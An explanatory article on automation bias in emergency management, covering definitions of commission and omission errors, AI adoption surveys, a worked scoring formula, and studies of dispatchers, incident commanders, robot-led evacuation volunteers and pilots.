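# Automation bias in emergency management: when operators over-trust machine recommendations, and what training and interface design do about it

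## What is automation bias, and where does it arise in emergency management?

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's wrong recommendation, or to miss a problem it fails to flag, even when other available information shows the error. Psychologists first described it in aircraft cockpits, and later researchers found it in hospitals. It has become a practical concern in emergency management because call handlers, fire commanders and evacuation advisers now use software that forecasts, ranks and recommends, and they may have only minutes to check its output.

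An invented case illustrates automation bias. At two in the morning, after a day of heavy rain, a flood-forecasting tool in a small river county's operations centre recommends evacuating Millside, a district on the east bank. It shows no warning for Ferry Lane on the west bank. The tool's terrain map predates a new embankment at Millside, which now pushes high water across to the other side. A river gauge at Ferry Lane has passed flood level and is still rising, and a resident there has just rung the emergency number because water is coming under her front door. The gauge reading is on a web page that nobody in the operations centre has open, and the record of the call is in the dispatch centre across town. The county's emergency manager looks at the tool's map, which has been right all season, and orders the evacuation of Millside. Six hundred people leave dry houses, and the residents of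 Ferry Lane receive no warning.

The emergency manager made two mistakes. Sending the order to Millside was a commission error, which means acting on machine advice that is wrong. Leaving Ferry Lane alone was an omission error, which means missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Without the gauge and the caller, neither mistake would count as automation bias. The manager would have had no other information, so following the tool would have been reasonable and the fault would lie with its map.

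The definition depends on whether contrary information was available, and in an emergency availability is a matter of degree. The gauge reading was public, but to find it the operator had to know it existed, open another page and work out which district it covered. Verification cost is the time and effort needed to check a recommendation against other evidence. With one person on duty at two in the morning, even a few minutes can be hard to spare.

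### The terms

The term "automation bias" comes from research on pilots. Kathleen Mosier, then working at NASA's Ames Research Center, and Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, described it in a 1996 book chapter on human decision makers and automated aids. Flight computers were then taking over navigation, fuel calculations and fault detection, largely because investigators blamed so many accidents on human error. Mosier and Skitka suspected that the aids would replace some old errors with new ones.

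*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on the research programme, gave the definitions of omission and commission errors that most later work follows. Skitka distinguished two forms of commission error, in which a person either follows the machine without checking it against other information or sees contrary information and follows the machine anyway. The emergency manager in the invented case never looked at the gauge. A colleague might have seen that the gauge disagreed with the map and decided that the gauge must be broken. Putting the gauge on the same screen as the map would help the manager but might not help the colleague.

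Some later definitions lean towards commission errors. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes people and organisations favouring a system's output even when other information contradicts it. That fits the Millside order better than the silence over Ferry Lane, where there was no output to favour. Omission errors deserve equal attention here because warning systems are silent most of the time, and their users come to read silence as an all-clear.

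Complacency, a related concept, means checking an automated system less often than its reliability warrants. If the emergency manager stopped opening the gauge page in July because the flood tool had been right since April, that may already be complacency, whether or not anything goes wrong in October. Complacency describes a habit of monitoring, while automation bias describes what happens to a decision. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that the two are different manifestations of overlapping phenomena, with attention central to both. They also concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals. An agency therefore cannot assume that seniority or a second person in the room will prevent it.

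Researchers who study AI advice use slightly different terms, which classify decisions by how they turn out. Over-reliance means following machine advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Researchers call under-reliance algorithm aversion when it comes from distrust of machines. Appropriate reliance means following right advice and rejecting wrong advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured these kinds of reliance and found that researchers still disagree about how to score them.

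| | The person follows the advice | The person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| The advice is wrong | Over-reliance (a commission error) | Appropriate reliance |

Omission errors fit the table only if the absence of a warning counts as advice. If no warning for Ferry Lane meant "take no action there", then the emergency manager followed wrong advice in that case too. Many experiments test only explicit recommendations, so they don't measure how people respond when a system gives no warning.

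The table leaves out trust because trust is an attitude, while reliance is behaviour, and Raees and Papangelis point out that the two can differ. An emergency manager may think poorly of the flood tool and use it anyway because the county has nothing better. Measuring users' trust with a questionnaire therefore doesn't show whether they catch the system's errors. Measuring how often they agree with the system isn't enough either. Someone who accepts every recommendation from a highly accurate tool will get good results overall, but Raees and Papangelis do not count that as appropriate reliance, since the person would have complied with bad advice too.

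All of this assumes that someone can establish afterwards whether the advice was right. An inspector can usually do this for a damage assessment by visiting the house, but forecasts are harder to judge. If a tool puts the chance of flooding at 30 per cent and recommends leaving, and the river then stops a foot short of the street, the recommendation may have been sound even though the evacuation proved unnecessary. Experimenters avoid this problem by fixing the right answer in advance, but an agency reviewing a real flood cannot, so it needs a scoring rule before it counts errors.

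### Who decides, and what the software recommends

A dispatcher takes emergency calls, judges their urgency and sends help, often within a minute or two and based on the caller's voice and answers. An incident commander, commonly a fire officer, is in charge of the response at the scene and decides where crews go and when they pull back. An emergency manager coordinates agencies, resources and public warnings, usually from an operations centre away from the scene. In *AI and the Future of Emergency Management*, a market study by the research organisation RAND, Jensen, Riposo and colleagues (2026) describe emergency managers as connectors and coordinators in a system where hospitals, utilities, police, public works departments and voluntary groups do much of the work.

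The legal power to order an evacuation often belongs to another official, such as a mayor, governor or sheriff, who acts on the emergency manager's advice. Two or three people may therefore have to accept a wrong recommendation before it reaches a household. This is a safeguard only if at least one of them looks at information other than the tool's output.

These officials use decision-support systems, which is software that informs or recommends but leaves the decision to a person. Dispatch software suggests how urgent a call is and which crew to send, and some newer systems listen to the conversation and alert the dispatcher to a likely cardiac arrest. For evacuations, Jensen and colleagues found products that activate pre-drawn evacuation zones, simulate a wildfire's growth to help time an order, or turn forecasts of flood depth and arrival time into recommended protective actions. Plume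 models forecast where gas or smoke will drift after a chemical release. Many of these models are decades old and use physics equations rather than machine learning, but an incident commander can defer to them too, so automation bias can arise without AI.

After a storm, image-recognition software compares satellite or drone pictures with earlier ones and sorts buildings into the damage categories used by the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). Other products draft public alerts and translate them. The newest tools are assistants built into operations-centre software that summarise incoming reports, write situation reports and answer typed questions about the incident. Jensen and colleagues see these assistants as a move from supplying data towards supplying judgment. An official who reads a summary is one step further from the evidence than one who reads a map, and has fewer chances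 to notice that a gauge reading and a caller's report contradict the summary.

The RAND researchers found that AI in public warning, protective decisions and evacuation is used mostly at the start of the process, to detect hazards, model their spread and draft text. Fixed rules or people still handle most of the work of issuing orders and moving residents. This eases the concern about machines acting on their own, but it makes a person the main safeguard against a bad forecast leading to a bad order. If that person tends to accept what is on the screen, the safeguard is weaker than the organisation chart suggests.

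Several features of the market affect how easily anyone can check a tool's output. About a third of the response products that Jensen and colleagues identified support both situational awareness (knowing what is happening) and operational decisions. They also observe that an office's choice of awareness tools affects which later tools it can use well, because nearly every other task draws on the same information. This implies, though they do not say so, that two screens can agree because they share a source. An emergency manager who checks the evacuation tool against the dashboard may be checking one satellite feed against itself. In the invented case, the river gauge and the caller were useful because neither depended on the flood tool's terrain map.

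Most of the products also need a continuous internet connection, which disasters can cut. If a feed fails without a clear notice, the map still shows no warning for Ferry Lane, and the person watching it cannot tell whether the river is calm or the connection has failed. Outdated information can cause similar problems. Users must keep supplying data, such as contact lists, records or sensor streams, to 44 per cent of the products, and they are least likely to have time for that during a disaster.

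Evidence that contradicts a machine's recommendation tends to be in a different system. Barr, Lesperance and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency Management of Tomorrow Research*, a study by Pacific Northwest National Laboratory for the US Department of Homeland Security, found that separate systems and processes leave large gaps in how emergency agencies share information and make decisions. They hope AI will combine the pieces into one shared picture. It might well do so and make checking easier, but operators would also rely more on that single picture, which would contain the combining software's errors as well as those of its sources.

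### How far adoption has gone

The best recent account of AI in American emergency management is a set of three reports published on 4 August 2026 as part of an initiative by the Markle Foundation, a US charity. They cover what companies sell, what officials use, and what the foundation thinks should happen next.

In RAND's study of the market, Jensen and colleagues identified 1,179 AI-enabled products from 717 companies between October 2025 and March 2026 that could serve emergency management. Response accounts for 53 per cent of the products, recovery for 36 per cent and preparedness for 12 per cent. About a quarter are built for the field, roughly another quarter have been used in it, and most of the rest are general products that an agency would have to adapt. The researchers counted products for sale but did not observe which ones agencies use or how well they perform, so the size of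 the market is weak evidence of how often anyone receives a machine recommendation, right or wrong.

To gauge how widely AI is used, Jensen and colleagues drew on surveys from 2025, chiefly one by Argonne National Laboratory. Only 11 per cent of local emergency management offices had AI in-house, as did 11 per cent of state offices. More had access to AI from any source, at 23 per cent of local offices and 58 per cent of state offices. Local offices serving more than half a million people were over twice as likely to have access as those serving fewer than 50,000. Jensen and colleagues concluded that most offices were still in the earliest stages of adoption, but warned that the surveys were more than a year old and that access may have grown since.

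Official access is also a poor measure of actual use. *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management* (Greenberg and Anderson, 2026) reports on workshops and interviews that Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute, held with 49 participants from 37 organisations. The participants most often mentioned large language models, the technology behind chatbots, which they used for research, summaries, translation, incident action plans and exercise scenarios. Some used a model approved by their agency. Others, or their staff, used personal accounts and said they entered only public information. The group was small, and people who agree to discuss AI may be keener on it than their colleagues, so the findings are better evidence of what kinds of use exist than of how common each one is. The Markle Foundation's *AI for Disasters + Emergencies* (2026) describes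 adoption as "already happening, but unevenly and informally", and lists over-reliance among the concerns that officials raised.

Where an agency had no approved model, managers worried that staff, especially inexperienced staff, would miss errors in a chatbot's output and base decisions or recommendations on it. To catch such errors, one jurisdiction has an experienced planner validate the model's output when it assesses emergency plans against set criteria. Few places could do the same. Greenberg and Anderson cite figures showing that more than half of local emergency management agencies have one full-time employee or fewer, and nearly a quarter have no dedicated staff. One official in the workshops, the only emergency manager in his jurisdiction, uses language models at night to research the plans he works on by day and has no colleague to read them.

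Bittle (2026) reports in *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* that in October 2026, after Hurricane Isaias reached the Gulf Coast, a county emergency manager in Alabama published an inaccurate graphic he had made with a chatbot. It showed where a "sting jet" of violent wind might threaten the coast. A meteorologist spotted the error and called Laura Myers, who directs the University of Alabama's Center for Advanced Public Safety. The manager acted on incorrect machine output, but whether this was automation bias in the strict sense depends on what other forecasts were available to him and whether he consulted them. Bittle adds that most emergency management agencies do not permit staff to use generative AI, but that Myers and most other experts believe its use is probably pervasive anyway.

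For now, automation bias in emergency management offices may arise most often in routine paperwork, when an official who is short of time reads a fluent machine-written draft and decides whether it needs checking. Unlike the flood tool's output, the draft can't be compared with a gauge reading, so the official has to decide which of its forty statements to doubt and then find the evidence for each.

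### Scoring a person and a tool together

Under-reliance matters as much as over-reliance in any attempt to fix the problem, and a little arithmetic shows why. Take a decision with two possible answers, evacuate or stay, so that rejecting wrong advice leads automatically to the right answer. The share of decisions that come out right is

A = r·f + (1 − r)·o

Here A is the accuracy of the person and the tool together, r is the share of advice that is right, f is the share of right advice that the person follows, and o is the share of wrong advice that the person rejects. The term r·f is the share of all advice that is right and followed, and (1 − r)·o is the share that is wrong and rejected. These two terms correspond to the cells marked "appropriate reliance" in the table above.

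Now suppose the tool makes 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong, so r = 0.9. An emergency manager who accepts them all has f = 1 and o = 0, and gets 90 decisions right.

A wary colleague who is less prone to automation bias catches 6 of the 10 wrong recommendations but also rejects 9 of the 90 right ones, so f = 0.9 and o = 0.6. This colleague makes 81 + 6 = 87 correct decisions, fewer than the 90 made by someone who accepts every recommendation.

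A discerning manager catches the same 6 errors and rejects only 2 correct recommendations. This gives 88 + 6 = 94 correct decisions, more than the tool alone.

Checking a tool's recommendations improves accuracy only if the person rejects more wrong recommendations than right ones. This gets harder as tools improve. Suppose a wary manager accepts 90 per cent of right recommendations and rejects 60 per cent of wrong ones. If the tool is right 70 per cent of the time, the manager makes 63 + 18 = 81 correct decisions in 100, compared with 70 from accepting everything. If the tool is right 99 per cent of the time, the manager makes only about 89.7 correct decisions in 100, compared with 99 from accepting everything. Training that makes people generally more suspicious could therefore improve decisions with a poor tool but worsen them with a good one. To tell which happened, a study needs to report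 how many right recommendations people rejected as well as how many wrong ones they caught.

If the choice is among twelve districts, rejecting the wrong one does not identify the right one, so A becomes an upper limit. The formula also ignores time, so an evacuation order can count as correct even if it arrives after the road has flooded, when it is useless to the people on the road.

Its largest simplification is that it treats all errors as equally bad, which they are not in an evacuation. A needless evacuation costs money, disrupts sleep, can injure frail people in transit, and may make residents slower to leave next time. If a necessary evacuation is missed, residents can drown. If, for illustration, a missed evacuation causes 20 units of harm and a needless one causes 1, the ranking of the three managers depends on whether the tool tends to miss necessary evacuations or recommend needless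 ones.

In one hypothetical case, all 10 of a tool's errors advise people to stay when they should leave, and managers err only by overruling sound advice to stay. In the opposite case, all 10 of the tool's errors are false alarms, and managers err only by overruling sound advice to leave.

| Manager | Accuracy | Harm if the tool misses floods | Harm if the tool raises false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
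| Accepts everything | 90% | 200 | 10 |
| Wary: catches 6 errors, rejects 9 right recommendations | 87% | 89 | 184 |
| Discerning: catches 6 errors, rejects 2 right recommendations | 94% | 82 | 44 |

The wary manager has the lowest accuracy with the tool that misses floods, but causes less than half the harm of the manager who accepts every recommendation. The wary manager's four missed evacuations and nine needless ones add up to 89 units of harm, compared with 200 for the other manager's ten missed evacuations. A little extra suspicion does little harm here, and it reduces the total whenever a missed evacuation is more than one and a half times as bad as a needless one.

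With the tool that raises false alarms, accepting every recommendation is the safest of the three courses. The discerning manager is the most accurate but causes 44 units of harm, compared with 10 for accepting everything, because the two sound recommendations that manager rejected were both warnings of real floods. Accepting everything causes less harm than discernment whenever a missed evacuation is more than three times as bad as a needless one, and few emergency managers would put the ratio lower than that.

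## What happens when emergency responders receive machine advice?

Few researchers have tested how well working emergency responders use a machine's output. In one study, eight incident commanders in a simulated fire relied too much on what a machine showed them, while in another, dispatchers taking real emergency calls in Copenhagen disregarded some correct alerts. In better-known experiments, people followed a robot through smoke or changed a life-or-death decision in response to random advice, but the participants were students and online volunteers.

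### Working responders

In *Incident Command Situation Assessment Utilizing Video Feeds from UAVs* (McGuirl, Sarter and Woods, 2014), eight incident commanders managed the response to a simulated fire at a petrochemical plant. They had a live video feed of the kind a drone supplies, alongside more traditional sources of information. Nearly all of them missed some important changes in the situation that were reported only through the other sources. With the video available, they searched fewer sources and cross-checked less. *Effects of Real-time Imaging on Decision-Making in a Simulated Incident Command Task*, the researchers' article on the same exercise, suggests that the commanders placed an "inappropriately high level of trust" in the imagery.

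The video contained no recommendations, and what it showed was accurate. The commanders' mistake was closer to an omission error, because they tended to miss changes that the video didn't show. Contrary information was available, as it was for Ferry Lane in the invented flood, so the case fits the strict definition of automation bias better than most of the experiments below.

The exercise is good evidence that experienced commanders can focus on one information channel and neglect the others, but eight people in one scenario are too few to estimate how often this happens. Commanders also miss things without drone video, so the video's effect depends on how often they would have missed these changes anyway.

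Dispatchers in Copenhagen trusted the machine too little rather than too much. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested software that analyzed emergency calls and recalculated every second the probability that the patient's heart had stopped. When the probability passed a set threshold, the software could display a conspicuous alert on the dispatcher's main screen. The dispatchers, who were nurses and paramedics, were free to ignore the alert, but those who accepted it had instructions to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle at once. The alert came without reasons, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out.

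Between September 2018 and December 2019, a computer program randomly assigned 5,242 calls flagged as possible cardiac arrests to two groups. Dispatchers saw the software's alert in one group but not in the other. Blomberg and colleagues then used Denmark's cardiac arrest registry to identify which patients had suffered an arrest, and compared how dispatchers in the two groups had handled those calls.

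| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Dispatcher missed the arrest | 22 | 32 |
| Dispatcher began instructions for resuscitation | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

The difference in recognition could have been due to chance (P = 0.15). The alert also made dispatchers only slightly faster. On average, they recognised an arrest 20 seconds after the alert appeared, compared with 22 seconds after a hidden alert would have appeared. In 22 calls, the dispatcher did not recognise the arrest even though the software had correctly displayed an alert. This is under-reliance as defined here, and Blomberg and colleagues concluded that dispatchers had not complied with the alerts.

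That conclusion needs some qualification, because the alert could have helped only a little. The researchers planned the trial around a ten-point gap between the software's recognition rate and the dispatchers'. But the comparison included only arrests that the software had flagged, and dispatchers who saw no alert recognised 90.5 per cent of those, so even if dispatchers had followed every alert, the rate could have risen by only 9.5 points. If dispatchers who saw alerts had missed arrests at the same rate as the others, they would have missed about 30, but they missed 22. The alert may therefore have helped them recognise about eight arrests they would otherwise have missed, or it may have made no difference. A rough calculation from the published counts puts its effect on the recognition rate between a slight loss and a gain of about seven points.

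The dispatchers also had a reason to be sceptical. Of the 2,581 alerts assigned to the group that saw them, 2,122 (82 per cent) were false. When a caller described a patient who seemed to be breathing, a dispatcher who trusted the caller's description over the alert was not obviously unreasonable. The trial cannot show whether the 22 misses came from distrust of machines, weariness with false alarms or a considered judgment about each call.

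Blomberg and colleagues calculated that if dispatchers had obeyed every alert in both groups, including the hidden ones, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances on a full emergency response, an increase of 2.7 per cent in such dispatches. That is about 28 extra dispatches for each extra arrest recognised. By the previous section's reasoning about unequal harms, obeying every alert is worthwhile if missing an arrest is more than 28 times as bad as sending a full response needlessly. Many ambulance services would probably accept that trade, since a cardiac arrest can kill within minutes. A service with no spare crews might not, and recognising an arrest does not guarantee that the patient survives.

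The trial does not show whether seeing a false alert made dispatchers more likely to send an unnecessary crew, because the main comparison excluded false alerts. Nearly two-thirds of patients whose calls triggered false alerts got a full cardiac-arrest response, but that figure combines alerts shown to dispatchers with alerts hidden from them.

The Copenhagen trial also doesn't establish whether dispatchers would wrongly take the absence of an alert as reassurance. The software failed to flag 15 per cent of the 1,110 confirmed arrests in the calls it processed, or roughly 170. Dispatchers in the trial had little reason to treat a blank screen as an all-clear, because half the alerts were hidden and overloaded servers kept the software from processing a quarter of the calls. In a service that ran the same tool reliably on every call, they would have much better grounds for doing so, and might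 start to rely on the absence of an alert.

With hindsight, Blomberg and colleagues thought they should have given dispatchers more training in using the alerts, and they also called for fewer false alarms. These remedies could conflict in practice, because training people to comply with a tool that is wrong four times in five would increase commission errors as well as the number of arrests recognised.

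### The unused forecasts at Fukushima

The best-known case of a government not using a machine's forecasts is the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011. Japan's SPEEDI computer system (the System for Prediction of Environmental Emergency Dose Information) forecast where the wind would carry radioactive material. To forecast doses, it needed data on what the reactors were releasing, but the disaster had cut that data off. Its operators ran it anyway with an assumed release of one unit an hour. The resulting forecasts could show which way a plume would drift but not how dangerous it would be.

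The ministers who ordered the first evacuations did not have these maps, and the authorities did not begin publishing SPEEDI results until 23 March. By then many residents of the town of Namie had taken refuge in its Tsushima district, north-west of the plant, which turned out to be one of the most heavily contaminated areas.

Japan's official investigators disagreed about whether the forecasts would have helped. The government's investigation committee thought that even forecasts of direction alone could have helped towns and residents choose when to leave and which way to go. The independent commission set up by Japan's parliament thought that, without data on the release, the forecasts were too unreliable for drawing the first evacuation zones. In 2014, Japan's new nuclear regulator decided not to base evacuations on SPEEDI.

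The investigators were partly answering different questions. A map too crude to set a boundary might still be good enough to warn people against sheltering to the north-west. But the wind shifted during those days, and nobody knew when the large releases would come, so the useful map is easier to identify now than it would have been then.

Fukushima is also an awkward example of under-reliance because the ministers making the decisions had not seen the forecast. Lower-level officials had it, but they doubted it because it was based on an assumed release, and they did not pass it on. An agency that studied only its decision-makers' trust in the software would have missed this problem.

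### Students and volunteers

The most quoted experiment on emergencies and machine advice tested people escaping from a building. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) recruited 26 volunteers at the Georgia Institute of Technology without telling them that the study was about emergencies. Each volunteer followed a brightly coloured robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room, completed a survey and read a magazine article. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, which took an efficient route for half the volunteers, but for the other half entered the wrong room and circled before finding the right one.

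The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot, now lit in red, pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. The doorway they had come in through was in another direction and marked with exit signs. All 26 followed the robot, including the half who had just watched it get lost.

With 16 more volunteers, the team tried harder to discourage people from following the robot. In one version, the robot stopped moving and an experimenter announced that it had broken down. In another, it pointed during the emergency towards a dark room, with furniture blocking the way. Robinette told R&D World, in *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016), that of the 42 people tested in total, 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it for instructions and three left by the marked exit. Everyone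 in the main experiment had followed the robot, so all five exceptions came from the extra 16.

The first 26 may not have done anything wrong. The robot was pointing to an exit, and someone who assumed it knew where the fire was might sensibly have gone that way. They disregarded its poor record, but they did not walk into danger they could see. The dark room is a much better test of a commission error. Most participants there did not leave the way they had come in, which is striking, but there were only six of them, according to *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, a set of slides by Wagner, one of the researchers.

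Wagner also reports that the volunteers rated the emergency low for realism and that few noticed the exit sign. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the researchers thought some people might have realised they were in no danger, followed the robot out of politeness, or assumed that following it was part of the study. In Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, they suggest instead that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. The experiment does not show which explanation is right.

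In the same group's earlier work, volunteers in a computer-simulated evacuation did not trust a robot that had already made mistakes. In the smoky corridor, a robot's bad navigation had no visible effect on whether people relied on it. Wagner thinks virtual tests may miss how a risky situation feels. If he is right, an agency that tests new software in a quiet training room could end up worrying about under-reliance when it should worry about over-reliance. But the online participants and the campus volunteers differed in more than their exposure to smoke, so this remains a plausible guess.

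These people were also evacuees who had no training for the task and were not responsible for anyone else. Their behaviour is more relevant to residents who receive a machine-written instruction to leave than to officials who decide whether to send it.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested much larger groups in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, with 135 undergraduates in a laboratory and 423 American adults online. Each participant flew a simulated armed drone to 12 destinations. At each destination, they saw eight aerial photographs for 650 milliseconds each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian symbol. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall the symbol and rate their confidence. A robot then gave its opinion, and the participant could change their answer before deciding whether to fire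 a missile.

The robot randomly disagreed with participants half the time, whether or not they were right, and participants did not learn the correct answers during the task.

| | Undergraduates | Online adults |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Kept their identification when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Accuracy before hearing the robot | 72.1% | 65.0% |
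| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

A little probability shows what the participants should have done. Suppose a person is right with probability p and an adviser, judging independently, is right with probability q. If they disagree on a question with two possible answers, one of them must be right, and the chance that it is the person is

p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)]

This is more than one half whenever p is greater than q, so people should change their answer only if they think the adviser is more accurate than they are. With random advice q is 0.5, and the expression reduces to p. An undergraduate whose own answers were right 72 per cent of the time would have been right just as often when the robot disagreed, and so had no reason to switch.

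The participants did not know that q was 0.5. On a five-point scale of ability at the task, the online group rated the robot 3.78 on average and themselves 2.85. Anyone who believed the robot was better was right to switch, but that belief was mistaken and based on very little evidence. The robot had told them that it could process such images but was fallible. It then disagreed with them half the time, and most people seem to have concluded that they were the ones getting it wrong.

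People who were unsure changed their answers more often. Among the undergraduates, those who did so had an average initial confidence of 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who kept their answers. The robot's appearance made little difference. The online adults reversed 67.9 per cent of identifications when a talking humanoid disagreed and 65.1 per cent when a box-shaped machine disagreed by text. Emergency software usually looks more like the box, so its plain appearance does little to protect operators from over-trusting it.

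In *Study* (2024), UC Merced's announcement of the results, Holbrook suggested that they could apply to emergencies, such as when an AI sways a paramedic's decision about which patient to treat first. The published paper is more cautious, describing the task as nothing like real military procedure and calling for experiments with people who have relevant expertise, including emergency medical staff.

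Holbrook's participants were probably closest to a dispatcher who has half-heard a caller on a bad line, because they had only their memory of something that had flashed past and could not look again. The experiment therefore cannot show whether people would check the machine's advice if they could, as an emergency manager with a river gauge can. Its result is also hard to reconcile with the one from Copenhagen, where trained staff did not simply adopt the machine's assessment. Unlike Holbrook's volunteers, the Copenhagen dispatchers had professional experience, a live caller and plenty of chances to learn that the alerts were often false.

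### Crisis professionals and AI

*To What Extent Should Emergency Managers Trust Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a Virginia Tech case study drawing on workshops with American emergency managers, found that most practitioners were cautious about AI and worried about bias and opaque reasoning. These findings describe attitudes and don't show how emergency managers act when they receive machine advice.

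Christopher Whyte's main experiment with crisis professionals, reported in *Artificial Intelligence and the "Great Machine" Problem* (2025), studied AI as part of a threat, not as a source of advice. According to the Wilder School at Virginia Commonwealth University, where Whyte works, almost 700 emergency management and homeland security professionals from the United States, Germany, Britain and Slovenia took part, though the paper's abstract describes the participants as American. They played through a foreign government's attempt to interfere in an election. Some faced human hackers, some faced hackers with AI assistance, and some heard that a "strategic" AI program was orchestrating the attack.

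Professionals who faced the AI-run attack hesitated more, doubted their training and were more likely to ask for further intelligence. Those who faced human hackers, with or without AI help, generally followed their training. A small group who believed that AI could eventually replace their profession altogether instead took risks and pressed ahead against their training. Whyte did not assign anyone that belief, so something else about these people may explain their recklessness. Nobody in the simulation received a recommendation from an AI, so the results cannot count as over-reliance or under-reliance. At most, they suggest that professionals' general views of AI affect how they act in a crisis.

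Whyte's later study comes closer. In two large simulations with military and policy professionals, he compared crises with no AI, with AI as a decision-support tool, and with AI that had authority to make decisions. Participants behaved much as they would without AI when it was only a tool, but when it had authority to decide, they hesitated, felt less certain and asked for more intelligence.

Most emergency software is a tool in this sense, so the lack of a visible change there deserves more attention than the hesitation. It could mean that professionals easily fit a decision aid into good habits, or equally that nothing about the aid prompts them to check it. To tell these apart, an experimenter would have to make the tool wrong on some occasions and record what people did. The request for more intelligence is similarly ambiguous, because it is sensible if the machine is wrong but dangerously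 delays action if the machine is right and the water is rising.

After the 2015 earthquake in Nepal, the relief organisation Rescue Global used an AI system from a British research project called ORCHID to help plan the response. The system combined satellite images, social media and reports from the public into a shared picture. SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), a review that a group of European science academies prepared for the European Commission, reports that responders under severe time pressure had the AI produce a first plan, which they then refined and tested themselves. Afterwards they used the system to watch for signs that the plan's assumptions no longer held.

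The responders saved time on detailed reworking and could compare more scenarios. Using software to monitor a plan's assumptions is also a promising way to reduce the work of checking it, because the software shows people which part is out of date. However, a monitor that uses the same data as the plan may have the same errors.

A team that edits a machine's draft plan is likely to concentrate on what the draft contains, and may not add a village that it left out. SAPEA credits the Nepal deployment with helping to save lives, but does not report how many faults the AI's drafts contained or how many the responders caught. It also presents the case as strong support for the idea of "human-agent collectives", and a member of its working group, Nick Jennings, was the lead author of the 2014 paper it cites for that idea. The case is therefore useful as a description of a way of working, but provides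 very little evidence about reliance on the AI.

### What researchers have measured

The literature on AI in disasters is large, but most of it does not examine how responders react to machine advice. In *Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios*, Domfeh and Dancy (2025) reviewed 51 peer-reviewed studies. They grouped the studies by function, such as decision support or coordination of resources, but did not count how many tested people with wrong advice. The results they relay mostly describe how well the technology performed, or how well a team performed when the technology worked. For example, a model for allocating temporary housing classified 85 per cent of cases correctly, and an augmented-reality system cut search-and-rescue time by 15 per cent.

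One set of experiments in the review, by Rastogi and colleagues, does show how people responded to incorrect predictions when given different amounts of time to decide. With 10 seconds, participants disagreed with the AI's wrong predictions 48 per cent of the time, and with 25 seconds they disagreed 67 per cent of the time. Domfeh and Dancy do not say who the participants were or what they were predicting, so the percentages may not hold in a dispatch room. It is plausible that more time helps people catch errors, but an extra 15 seconds on every call would delay the emergency response.

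SAPEA's working group found that analysts, incident managers and field teams have taken up AI unevenly, and that evidence on this uptake is fairly sparse. The group treats over-trust and under-trust as mismatches between a person's confidence in a system and what it can do. Trusting a system beyond its abilities, or beyond the conditions in which it has been validated, contributes to automation bias. But people may also avoid an AI system after seeing it make a mistake, so more exposure does not necessarily increase trust.

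SAPEA names two features of disasters that make this fit harder to achieve. A model trained on one region, hazard or type of building performs worse on others, so good results in a flood may not predict how well it will work in an earthquake. Teams also receive more information than they can coordinate, which leads to worse decisions. SAPEA attributes overconfidence less to a lack of explanations than to users not knowing whether the model suits the current crisis, how uncertain its output is, or how to reverse its recommendations.

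This account is reasonable and fits the Copenhagen and Fukushima cases, where doubts about the output had some basis. However, much of the evidence for it comes from outside disaster response, including general research on automation and studies of cancer diagnosis. SAPEA acknowledges that crises have their own constraints, such as urgency, and that there is often no settled right answer to compare a system with.

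The shortage of evidence matters most when an agency has to decide how much human control to keep. It could require a person to approve every evacuation recommendation, or let the software act within limits while a person stands by to overrule it. SAPEA found plenty of work on establishing human control over weapons, automated vehicles and medical systems, but no evidence yet on how much control is adequate for different uses in crisis management.

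## What did experiments with pilots establish?

Research on automation bias began in the cockpit because flight computers had changed much of the pilot's job from flying to watching. The Flight Safety Foundation (1989) described the modern pilot as a manager who mainly monitored displays for deviations, which were rare because the systems were so reliable. People are poor at watching for rare events, and the Foundation linked this weakness to accidents and near-accidents, particularly among tired crews.

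Cockpits also suited experiments because, in a simulator, researchers could make one instrument give a false message, know which other instruments contradicted it, and record what the pilot did.

### The false engine fire

*Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) reports the best-known test of professional pilots. Pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, which have computer screens in place of most dials, made simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, using displays very like those of a Boeing 747-400. During the flights, the alerting system gave a false warning of an engine fire. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), the experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that they could check five other indicators of an engine fire.

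Virtually all the pilots shut the engine down. On a questionnaire afterwards, they answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. The shutdown was therefore a commission error by their own standard, though it could otherwise be defended as prudent because a needless shutdown usually does less harm than a fire.

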